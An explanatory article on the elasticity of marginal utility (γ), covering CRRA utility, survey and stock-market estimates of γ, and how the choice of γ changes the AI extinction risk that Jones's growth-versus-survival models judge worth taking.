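# Estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility and how much AI extinction risk they justify

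## What the elasticity of marginal utility is

The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists use "utility" to mean well-being, and "marginal utility" is the utility that one more dollar of consumption adds. A hundred dollars means more to a family that struggles with the rent than to a family with two houses, and almost every economic model includes some version of this fact. If consumption rises by one per cent and marginal utility falls by two per cent, the elasticity is 2. Some papers write it as θ or η, and many, including most of those on AI, write it as γ (gamma).

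Economists need this number to decide how heavily a government should discount benefits to richer future generations, how steeply to tax high incomes, and how much insurance people should want. More recently, some have asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. The answer depends largely on γ. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) showed that, under one set of assumptions, the risk worth taking was about one in three when γ was 1 but only about 4 per cent when γ was 2.

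### The formula

Most applied work uses a utility function in which γ is the same at every level of consumption. Economists call it CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion. For a person who consumes c, it is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

Here "log" is the natural logarithm, used at γ = 1 because the upper line would divide by zero there. The constant ū ("u-bar") matters only when the model includes death.

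Marginal utility is the slope of this function, u′(c) = c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls by a factor of 2^γ. An extra dollar is then worth 71 per cent of what it was worth before the doubling if γ = 0.5, 50 per cent if γ = 1, 25 per cent if γ = 2, and 12.5 per cent if γ = 3.

These differences grow as consumption rises. If consumption rises tenfold, which would take about 24 years at 10 per cent annual growth, an extra dollar keeps 32 per cent of its original value if γ is 0.5, 10 per cent if γ is 1, one per cent if γ is 2 and a tenth of one per cent if γ is 3. These figures assume that γ stays constant over this whole range. No country has had an average consumption ten times that of the United States today, so any model of explosive growth has to extrapolate well beyond the incomes economists used to estimate γ.

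### Three uses of one number

Standard models value a situation by adding up the same function u over every possible outcome (weighted by its probability), every year, and every person. The same γ therefore governs choices about risk, choices between present and future consumption, and choices about distribution between people.

One is the choice between a safe income and a gamble. For example, a coin toss might double a person's income for life on heads and cut it on tails. The faster marginal utility falls, the less the doubling is worth relative to the loss, and the smaller the cut the person will risk. In this setting economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which gives CRRA utility its name.

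γ also affects choices about timing. Suppose a person's income and spending will double next year, and she can pay a $200 bill now or a larger bill then. A dollar will matter less to her once she is richer, so she should be willing to pay more later. Leaving impatience aside, she would accept a later bill of up to $283 if γ is 0.5, $400 if it is 1, $800 if it is 2 and $1,600 if it is 3. A person with a high γ wants smooth consumption and needs a large reward to consume little one year and much more the next. Macroeconomists usually describe this preference with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, which is how much planned consumption growth rises when the interest rate rises by one percentage point. Under CRRA utility ψ equals 1/γ, so if γ is 2, planned growth rises by half a point.

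The last use of γ is to compare gains to different people. If a thousand dollars can go to one family, or a larger sum to a family with twice the income, γ determines how large the second gift must be to do as much good as the first. The table shows the arithmetic for the coin toss and the gift.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Largest income cut worth risking on an even chance of doubling income | Gift to a family with twice the income that does as much good as $1,000 |
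|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 66% | $1,414 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | $2,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | $4,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | $8,000 |

Each branch of economics has tended to use the elasticity for its own purposes. Hall and Jones point out in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that the same utility function is described as having constant relative risk aversion in finance and a constant elasticity of intertemporal substitution in macroeconomics. One number can serve every purpose because of how the models add up utility, but real people may not add it up that way. For example, a person can dislike uncertainty for its own sake, beyond the fact that losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one pleases, or care little about smoothing her own spending but a great deal about poverty.

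In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about all three. Their data come from a telephone survey of 278 Americans in February 2005. Interviewers reached 207 of them again that August, and the repeat answers let the team estimate how much of the variation was error. Like the examples above, the questions asked people to compare a safe job with a risky one, a bill now with a bigger bill after their income doubles, and a gift to a family like their own with a gift to a richer or poorer one.

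The median γ was 0.59 for timing. For inequality it was 2.28 when the other family had half the respondent's income and 2.74 when it had twice as much. For risk it was 4.72 when the risky job might double the person's income and 12.92 when it could add at most 20 per cent. The highest median is about twenty-two times the lowest.

The exact values are not very reliable, because the choices were hypothetical, the sample was small, and Kimball and colleagues themselves warn that the questions are difficult and that the wording affects the answers. But the answers were not just noise. People who showed high aversion to inequality on one version of the question also showed it on the other (a correlation of 0.84), and the two risk questions agreed in the same way (0.87). A person's γ for risk was only weakly correlated with their γ for inequality (around 0.3, imprecisely estimated) and had almost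 no relation to their γ for timing. The gap between 4.72 and 12.92 is evidence against the CRRA formula even as a description of attitudes to risk alone, because the questions were of one kind and differed only in their stakes.

A larger survey, *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009), had a similar result. It asked more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people living now, and inequality over time, and found the three sets of preferences only weakly correlated. The paper is about climate change, where γ helps to set the discount rate, and it concludes that people's attitudes to risk or present inequality may be a poor guide to their attitudes to inequality over time.

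Some economic models, such as those with Epstein–Zin preferences, use separate parameters for risk and timing. Separating them can matter for policy. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) note in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* that it sometimes lowers the high discount rates economists infer from real-world behaviour to near the low rates that others defend on principle. But many models, including Jones's, use a single γ, so anyone using them has to decide which kind of evidence to base it on.

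### Why 1 is the dividing line

In the 2005 survey, the median for timing was below 1 and the other medians were above 1. This difference matters more than its size suggests, because utility behaves differently when the elasticity is below 1 than when it is above 1.

When γ = 2 and consumption is measured in units of today's level, the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū. Raising consumption from today's level to infinity would add one unit of utility. The first doubling provides half of that gain, and a tenfold rise provides nine-tenths. With γ = 3, the total possible gain is smaller, and the first doubling provides three-quarters of it.

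With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69 units, so there is no ceiling. With γ = 0.5, each doubling adds more than the last. The total gain still available is the sum of marginal utility, c^(−γ), at every level of consumption above today's. When γ is above 1, marginal utility falls fast enough for this sum to be finite, equal to 1/(γ−1), and economists call utility "bounded". When γ is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and utility is "unbounded". Jones concludes that if γ is above 1, even an AI singularity that made consumption infinite would give a person no more than ū in any year.

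Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, but the ceiling matters little in practice when γ is only slightly above 1. At γ = 1.01, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^30 to bring utility halfway to the ceiling, so for any growth that could happen, the function is practically logarithmic. At γ = 1.5, a fourfold rise gets halfway and a hundredfold rise gets nine-tenths of the way. Estimates of 1.1 and 2 both imply bounded utility, but getting halfway to the ceiling takes roughly a thousandfold rise in consumption at 1.1 and only a doubling at 2.

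### Life, death and the constant ū

The constant ū doesn't affect choices between incomes, because adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome leaves their order unchanged. Much of economics ignores it for this reason. The economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out in 1988 that the constant does matter when choices affect how long people live, and Hall and Jones build on his point. In their simplest model, lifetime utility is the utility of a year multiplied by the number of years a person expects to live. A higher ū raises the utility of each year, which makes extra years more valuable compared with extra consumption.

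When γ is above 1, a model of life and death needs the constant ū. Economists usually set the utility of being dead at zero, which is an arbitrary choice. With γ = 2 and no constant, the utility of a year of life is −1/c, which is negative at every income, so the model implies that everyone prefers death to life and a shorter life to a longer one. Adding a large enough ū makes the utility of a year of life positive.

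With ū in place, it is possible to ask what a year of life is worth. Economists write the answer as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c)

The top of the fraction, u(c), is the utility of a year alive compared with being dead. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), turns it into dollars, and dividing again by c turns the dollars into years of the person's own consumption. For CRRA utility the result is

v(c) = ū c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), if γ is not 1

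v(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

Economists can estimate v(c), but not ū, from people's behaviour. They look at what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of dying, and scale it up to one death avoided to get the value of a statistical life. Jones takes a typical American figure of $10 million for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 per year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and v is about 6. If every dollar were worth the same to a person, v would be 1. It is higher because the dollars that keep her fed and housed are worth far more to her than the last ones she spends, and she loses all of them when she dies.

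Once v is known for today's consumption, the choice of γ determines ū. If today's consumption is again set to 1, v = 6 requires ū to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. All three versions give the same value for a year of life today, but their values diverge as people get richer. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 6.7 years of consumption with γ = 1, 13 with γ = 2 and 25.5 with γ = 3. γ therefore governs the trade-off between growth and survival, because when it is high, growth quickly makes life too valuable to risk for more growth.

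When γ is below 1, Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, leaves out ū, so v stays at 1/(1−γ) however rich people become. To match today's v of 6, γ would have to be about 0.83. Hall and Jones observe that many older studies of the value of life also had no ū, and so had to keep γ between zero and one. A low γ in those studies may therefore reflect the missing constant more than people's preferences.

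Even with ū added, utility is still negative below some level of consumption, and the model treats life below that level as worse than death. In the 2013 paper Jones calls the level very low for plausible values and sets the issue aside. With v = 6 at $40,000, it is only about $100 a year when γ is 1, but about $5,700 when γ is 2 and about $11,000 when γ is 3. Jones puts living standards in the United States at around fifty times those of the least developed countries, so with γ at 2 or 3 the model implies that most lives in those countries are not worth living. That is plainly wrong, and the curve may also be unreliable at consumption levels far above those in the United States today, such as fifty times higher.

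The decision about AI is a gamble in which losing means death rather than a smaller income. The gains would arrive over years and go to people much richer than any economists have surveyed, so the decision isn't purely a matter of risk, timing or inequality. Economists have estimated γ from share prices, savings, working hours, tax schedules, survey answers about happiness and the pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. An estimate can be sound for its own purpose and still be a poor guide for this decision, so we need to ask which ones bear on a choice between higher consumption and survival.

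## Jones's model of AI growth against extinction

Jones built two models of the choice between higher consumption and survival. In the first, society runs a dangerous AI and decides only when to switch it off. In the second, society either adopts the AI permanently or does without it, and the risk of extinction comes all at once. Both models use the CRRA formula, start by valuing a year of life at six years of consumption, and leave the decision to a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who maximizes the sum of everyone's expected utility. Jones released the models as a working paper in 2023 and published a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

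### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs in the first model, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction each year. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start. The planner picks T, humanity either dies out or survives, and the survivors consume c in every year from then on. Expected welfare is

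e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

where N is the population and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Because N and ρ multiply the whole expression, they have no effect on the best choice of T. A larger population has more to lose from extinction, but it has more to gain from growth in the same proportion, and the same goes for a longer future.

Suppose the AI has already run for some time and the planner considers one more year. The extra year brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c) for every year of the future. It also raises consumption by a fraction g. Each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should carry on while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

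v(c) = g/δ

The AI should therefore run until v(c), the value of a year of life, reaches g/δ years of consumption. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, so each year of growth makes another year of extinction risk harder to justify.

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10 per cent, five times the rate at which American incomes have grown for 150 years, as a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI. For the extinction risk δ he tries 1 and 2 per cent, values he calls "completely made up". With a 1 per cent risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner stops using AI when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10 years of consumption.

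The growth required depends on γ. With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c if γ is 1, so log c has to rise by 4 and consumption by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year is 67 per cent. If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. The table also has a row for γ = 1.5, calculated from the same condition.

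| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The planner with γ = 1 continues until the gain is three times that large. The planner with γ = 2 stops after a gain that the United States would get in about 23 years of ordinary growth.

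If the annual risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5. A year of American life is already worth 6, so for any γ of 1 or more the planner never turns the AI on. The threshold is an annual risk of 1.67 per cent, which is 10 per cent divided by 6. Just below it, the planner is cautious even with γ = 1. For example, at 1.5 per cent the formula gives 6.7 years of use and a total risk of 9.5 per cent.

Jones concludes that the answer under log utility (γ = 1) is very sensitive to the annual risk. This is awkward, since nobody knows the annual risk to within a percentage point. Oddly, the formula also implies that the planner runs a safer AI for so much longer that the total risk of extinction rises. At an annual risk of 0.5 per cent, she runs it for 140 years, accepts a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and makes consumption 1.2 million times higher than today. As the annual risk approaches zero, the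 total risk she accepts approaches 63 per cent.

A higher γ removes most of this sensitivity. The total risk the planner accepts depends on g and δ only through their ratio, and its maximum over all ratios is 5.4 per cent if γ is 2 and 2.9 per cent if γ is 3. For anyone confident that γ is at least 2, it matters much less that Jones made up the annual risk, because no growth rate or annual risk in this model would justify a total risk much above 5 per cent.

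Jones says little about values of γ below 1, where the planner behaves very differently. With v still 6 today and an annual risk of 1 per cent, a planner with γ = 0.95 uses AI for 67 years and accepts a 49 per cent risk of extinction. At 0.9 or lower, the planner never switches the AI off. Extinction becomes certain in the long run, but survivors' utility grows faster than the chance of survival falls, so expected welfare keeps rising. With an annual risk of 2 per cent, the planner never switches it off at any γ below 0.8. The median of 0.59 that Kimball and colleagues found for choices about timing is well below both thresholds. It is hard to believe that the people they interviewed would have endorsed certain extinction, so either their answers about timing are a poor guide to this decision or the formula fails at such high consumption.

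The first model also shows why rich and poor people might disagree about AI. The stopping rule sets the same target level of consumption wherever people start. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 1 per cent, people who consume half the American average would want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent. People who consume twice the average would not want to run it at all. With γ = 1, both groups would want to run it, the poorer group for 47 years and the richer group for 33.

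But humanity can make this choice only once, and everyone shares the risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

### A single gamble

The second model follows consumption and population over time, and the planner either adopts AI or does not. Consumption grows forever at 2 per cent a year without AI and at 10 per cent with it, but everyone may die on the day society adopts it. In this model, δ is the probability of that one-time risk, and the tolerable risk δ* is the highest δ at which the planner still adopts AI.

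Jones assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. The planner also discounts the future, and after allowing for births this takes off another 1 per cent a year. Together these make an effective discount rate, r, of 2 per cent. For γ above 1 and today's consumption set to 1, adding up utility over all future years gives welfare per person alive today:

U = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

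The first term is what welfare would be if everyone's utility were always at its ceiling. The second is how far people fall short of that ceiling while they are still getting richer. One unit of U equals the value of a year of today's average consumption, measured at today's marginal value.

The case of γ = 2 is easy to work through by hand. There ū is 7, so the ceiling is 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI the shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, so welfare is 325. With AI the shortfall is 1/0.12 = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. The planner is indifferent when the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 equals 325, so the tolerable risk is

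δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 per cent

Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. The shortfall is then zero and welfare reaches its maximum of 350, but the tolerable risk rises only to 7.1 per cent. In this calculation, ordinary growth of 2 per cent already gives people 93 per cent of that maximum, so no increase in consumption could justify a risk above 7.1 per cent.

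Jones reports results for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3, and the other rows of this table apply his equation to different values of γ. The last two columns also assume that the death rate halves.

| γ | δ* with 10% growth | δ* with infinite consumption | δ* with 10% growth and half the death rate | δ* with infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% | 49% |
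| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.18% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

In the first column, the tolerable risk falls by 30 percentage points between γ = 1.01 and γ = 2, but by only 3 between γ = 2 and γ = 3, because γ has a large effect on the gain from AI and little effect on the loss from extinction. Welfare without AI, which extinction would eliminate, is 350 at γ = 1.01, 325 at γ = 2 and 305 at γ = 10. It changes little because Jones adjusts ū to keep v at 6 today. The gain from faster growth is 189, 17 and less than half a unit at the same values of γ.

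The gain shrinks most between γ = 1 and γ = 2 because the benefits of growth fade six times as fast at 2 as at 1, but less than twice as fast at 3 as at 2. The value to the planner of an extra 1 per cent of consumption falls by r for each year further in the future it comes, because of discounting, and by another (γ − 1) × g, because people are getting richer. On the AI growth path, that adds up to 2 per cent a year if γ is 1, 12 per cent if γ is 2 and 22 per cent if γ is 3. The higher consumption of people living 50 years from now therefore still counts for a lot at γ = 1 but for almost nothing at γ = 2.

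Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 therefore lowers the acceptable extinction risk by about 25 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only three, from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. The second change still cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. If the actual risk were 3 per cent, the planner would go ahead at γ = 2 and refuse at γ = 3.

The choice of γ also determines how much the assumed growth rate matters. If γ is 1, the tolerable risk would be 18 per cent if AI raised growth to 5 per cent and 67 per cent if AI raised it to 30 per cent. If γ is 2, the same two growth rates would give tolerable risks of 3.2 per cent and 6.3 per cent. A good forecast of AI's effect on growth is therefore much more important for deciding what risk is worth taking if γ is near 1 than if it is 2.

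The starting value of life also affects the tolerable risk, but less than γ does. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the tolerable risk would be 50 per cent at γ = 1 and 8.7 per cent at γ = 2. If it were worth twelve, the figures would be 24 per cent and 2.6 per cent.

In the Stanford article, Jones says that 10 per cent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is nearly true if γ is 2 or 3, where the first two columns of the table are close, but far from true near γ = 1, where the tolerable risk rises from 35 per cent with 10 per cent growth to 93 per cent with a singularity.

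When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. At γ = 0.9, his equation gives a tolerable extinction risk of 56 per cent for 10 per cent growth. At 0.8 or below, 10 per cent growth is enough to justify any risk short of certain extinction, because utility grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it and total discounted utility is infinite.

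Jones reacted in a similar way to the one-in-three result. In a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he said the model had taught him "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Most people would probably agree with him. But a γ chosen to fit a judgement about extinction can't also be independent support for that judgement. Someone could also have log utility over ordinary gambles with income and still refuse this one, for example because they think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths involved.

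This is why evidence about γ from other parts of life is useful. Later results also depend on whether utility is bounded. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that their case for avoiding the gamble fails only if utility is unbounded.

In the same talk Jones gave lower figures than the working paper, about 2 per cent at γ = 2 and half a per cent at γ = 3. He did not show the calculation, but the working paper's equation gives similar numbers, 2.3 and 0.7 per cent, if the effective discount rate is about half a per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. The talk's figures fall even more sharply from γ = 1 to γ = 2 than the paper's.

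### If AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore assumes that the death rate halves, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The tolerable risk rises to 57 per cent at γ = 1.01, 29 per cent at γ = 2 and 26.5 per cent at γ = 3. He calls the assumption speculative, but adds that 10 per cent growth is too.

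The ceiling on utility does not limit the gains from longer life, because an extra year adds a whole year's utility however rich a person already is. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Both are chances of dying, and it makes little difference to an individual which one kills her.

γ can then push the tolerable risk no lower than 25 per cent. As γ rises, the gain from extra consumption shrinks towards nothing, and what remains is a comparison between amounts of life. Without AI the planner counts 1/0.02 = 50 years per person, after discounting and deaths. With the lower death rate she counts 1/0.015, or about 66.7. She breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by 66.7 equals 50, which is a 75 per cent chance of survival. The lowest possible value of δ* is therefore 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25 per cent. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential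 Risk'*, a summary of Jones's work for non-economists, explains the floor in much the same way.

With longer lives, the tolerable risk falls only from 29 to 25 per cent as γ rises from 2 to 10. γ still matters near 1, where the value of consumption adds more than 20 percentage points to the floor. But a better estimate of γ would barely change the tolerable risk for someone who is sure that it is above 2, and that person ought to ask how much AI would reduce deaths. Jones said in the San Francisco talk that he had thought of himself as someone who would accept a risk of perhaps half a per cent, but that his own preferences now seemed to allow 25 per cent.

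Much smaller medical gains would also outweigh consumption. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the floor on tolerable risk would be 5 per cent. At γ = 3 and 10 per cent growth, the tolerable risk would be 6.8 per cent, more than twice what infinite consumption alone could justify.

These numbers probably overstate the case for taking the risk, because the comparison is with a world in which the death rate never improves. Ordinary medicine has long reduced death rates and would presumably continue to. If the death rate halved after 50 years without AI, the floor would drop from 25 per cent to 16 per cent, still far above the 1.9 per cent that the planner accepts at γ = 3 when AI brings only consumption.

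### Caring more about the future

The discount rate cancels out in the first model but affects the results of the second. Jones lowers the part of it that comes from time preference and births from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, which lowers the effective rate without AI from 2 per cent to 0.55 per cent. He reports the results for infinite consumption.

| γ | δ*, death rate unchanged: higher discounting | δ*, death rate unchanged: lower discounting | δ*, death rate halved: higher discounting | δ*, death rate halved: lower discounting |
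|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

When AI brings only consumption, a planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk. Extinction would destroy the whole future, but faster growth mainly benefits people alive in the next century or so. At 2 per cent growth, people would be about 20 times richer in 150 years even without AI, and with γ = 2 they would already be close to the ceiling on utility. Giving more weight to later generations therefore increases the loss from extinction much more than the benefit of AI. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the tolerable risk, even if AI would make consumption infinite.

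Lower death rates reverse the effect because every later generation lives longer, so the gain grows as the planner puts more weight on the future. With the lower discounting, the planner counts 1/0.0055 = 182 years per person without AI and 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years with it. She would accept a 91 per cent risk of extinction to move from 182 years to 2,000, and γ has almost no influence on this.

The 91 per cent figure is sensitive to the choice of time preference, though. If Jones had set time preference net of births at −0.5 per cent, the effective rate with AI would have been zero, welfare would have been infinite, and the planner would have accepted any risk short of certainty. Part of the result also comes from population growth. The birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts all the extra people.

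Jones checks this with a simpler case, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. If the planner doesn't discount the future, total welfare is proportional to lifespan, so doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. This calculation is the more believable of the two because it doesn't depend on endless population growth, but it still adds up utility across people, so a world with twice as many person-years counts as twice as good.

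### What Jones leaves out

Jones does not present the models as an answer to whether society should shut down AI, and he does not address how anyone could do so. He lists two other omissions in the working paper.

The first is that investment in safety may reduce the danger. A planner who expects this should consider waiting, even if today's risk is below δ*, because δ* is the most risk the planner would accept if the only alternative were never to use the AI. This threshold becomes the right test only when waiting and further research would no longer reduce the risk.

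In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

The model also omits any difference between extinction and other deaths. Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same 10 per cent chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that a model reflecting this view could produce lower thresholds.

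The planner counts future people, but the model makes births proportional to the number of people alive, so a population that loses a tenth of its members has a tenth fewer descendants forever. In reality a population can recover from a disaster of that size, which makes the disaster less bad than the model implies and extinction worse by comparison. This objection applies especially to the mortality result, because the 25 per cent floor depends on counting the two kinds of death equally.

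Houlden notes that in the first model consumption doesn't grow at all unless the AI is running, which makes AI look better than it should. The second model corrects this by including 2 per cent growth without AI, but with AI, growth still jumps to 10 per cent on the first day.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a reason to doubt such a jump. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones that machines can't yet do, which he calls "weak links", hold back the rest. He expects these weak links to delay the large gains from AI, but the dangers may come sooner. For instance, someone could use a system with superhuman programming skill to attack a virology lab.

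His earlier equation can show how much a delay would matter. Suppose society takes the whole extinction risk today, but growth stays at 2 per cent for another 20 years before rising to 10 per cent, and AI does not lower the death rate. The tolerable risk falls from 35 to 26 per cent at γ = 1.01, from 4.9 to 2.3 per cent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 0.6 per cent at γ = 3. The delay reduces the tolerable risk by about a quarter at the lowest γ and by more than two-thirds at the highest, because at a high γ people who have had 20 more years of ordinary growth gain much less from extra consumption.

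## Stock returns and the equity premium puzzle

Savers can hold government bills, which pay a known return, or company shares, which pay more on average but can lose much of their value in a year. Economists call the extra average return on shares the equity premium. The higher γ is, the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, so the more they should dislike the risk of holding shares and the larger the premium they should demand. Economists can therefore use the premium to estimate γ from what people do with their savings instead of their answers to hypothetical questions. The resulting estimates are so high that few economists believe them, and the profession has argued for four decades about why.

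### Why the premium should depend on γ

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to move one more dollar from bills to shares for a year. If the move raises her expected utility, she should make it and then consider another dollar. If it lowers her expected utility, she should move money the other way. She stops when the last dollar makes no difference, which means that

E[u′(c) × (Rs − Rb)] = 0

Rs is the return on shares, Rb is the return on bills, c is the investor's consumption at the end of the year, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Marginal utility, u′(c), is in the equation because a dollar lost when she is poor matters more than a dollar gained when she is rich.

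Each extra percentage point of consumption growth lowers marginal utility by about γ per cent. Marginal utility is therefore roughly proportional to 1 − γ(g − ḡ), where g is the year's growth in consumption and ḡ is average growth. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

E[Rs − Rb] ≈ γ × E[(g − ḡ) × (Rs − Rb)]

The left side is the premium. The average on the right is a covariance, which is large when shares do well in years of fast consumption growth and badly in years of slow growth. The return on bills changes little from year to year, so the result is

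equity premium ≈ γ × covariance of share returns with consumption growth

Campbell (1996), in *Consumption and the Stock Market*, describes the covariance as the quantity of risk and γ as its price. In this theory volatility alone earns no premium, so an asset whose price moves independently of consumption should return no more than bills on average. People even buy insurance policies that lose money on average, because they pay out when money is scarce.

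### How large γ has to be

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, compared this theory with American data for 1889 to 1978. After inflation, the Standard and Poor's share index returned an average of 6.98 per cent a year and short-term safe securities returned 0.80 per cent. The premium was 6.18 per cent, with a standard error of 1.76. Consumption per person grew by an average of 1.8 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of only 3.6 percentage points.

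In Mehra and Prescott's model, one household stands for everybody and consumes the economy's whole output, and a share is a claim on that output. Growth each year is either 5.4 per cent or −1.8 per cent. They chose these rates, and the odds of moving between them, to match the average and variability of real growth and its slight tendency to rebound after a bad year. They then tried every γ from 0 to 10 with every degree of impatience, and kept the combinations that gave a safe interest rate between 0 and 4 per cent. The largest equity premium among these was 0.35 per cent.

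Allowing for rarer but larger swings in growth raised the maximum premium only to 0.39 per cent. Real companies owe fixed payments to workers and lenders, which makes their shares riskier than a claim on the whole economy. When Mehra and Prescott added such payments to the model, equal to 90 per cent of expected output, the premium rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The model's premium is small because consumption varies so little. At γ = 2, a dollar in one of the model's bad years is worth only 15 per cent more than a dollar in a good year. At γ = 10 it is worth about twice as much. A later review, *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (Mehra and Prescott, 2003), solves a similar model for the γ that would reproduce the observed premium and gets 47.6. At that γ, a dollar in a bad year would be worth about 29 times as much as a dollar in a good year, though consumption in the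 two differs by only about 7 per cent.

Other ways of measuring the covariance give different estimates of γ. In Campbell's data for 1947 to 1993, consumption growth was even steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent a year, and its quarterly correlation with share returns was only 0.21. The table applies the formula to both sets of data. The rows with perfect correlation show how low γ could be if shares and consumption always moved together.

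| American data | Assumption about share returns | γ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1978 | Shares are a claim on all consumption | 48 |
| 1889–1978 | Actual volatility, perfect correlation with consumption | 10 |
| 1947–1993 | Actual volatility, perfect correlation with consumption | 45 |
| 1947–1993 | Actual volatility, actual quarterly correlation | 210 |

The highest figure is probably too high, because people take time to adjust their spending when share prices change. Parker (2001) argues that the covariance within a single period therefore understates the risk of shares, and that it is better to measure it over several years. Using the one-year correlation that Campbell reports, 0.34, lowers the estimate from 210 to about 130.

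Campbell made the same calculation for 12 rich countries and usually needed a γ many times larger than 10, so the puzzle does not depend on one country. Chance may have inflated the American premium, but even a premium of 3 per cent, near the bottom of the range implied by the standard error, would require a γ of 24 in the model that treats shares as a claim on all consumption.

People with a γ of 48 would behave very strangely. Offered a coin flip that would either double their income for life or cut it for life, they would refuse if the cut were more than 1.5 per cent. The limit would be about 7 per cent for people with a γ of 10 and a third for people with a γ of 2.

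Mehra and Prescott based their upper limit of 10 for γ on research from outside the stock market. The estimates they cite, from sources that include household savings and portfolios and farmers' choices, lie between about zero and 2, so a limit of 10 was meant to be generous. They used this limit to show that the standard model of share prices fails. Citing 10 as the γ implied by share prices therefore misreads their argument.

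### The risk-free rate puzzle

Raising γ also affects the interest rate on safe assets. In the 2003 version of the model the rate is approximately

safe rate ≈ impatience + γ × average growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

The first term reflects impatience, since impatient people save only if they receive interest. The middle term reflects the desire for smooth consumption. People who expect to be richer next year want to borrow against their future income, but they cannot all borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until they no longer want to. The last term lowers the rate because people who face uncertainty want to save for bad years. This effect is small unless γ is large.

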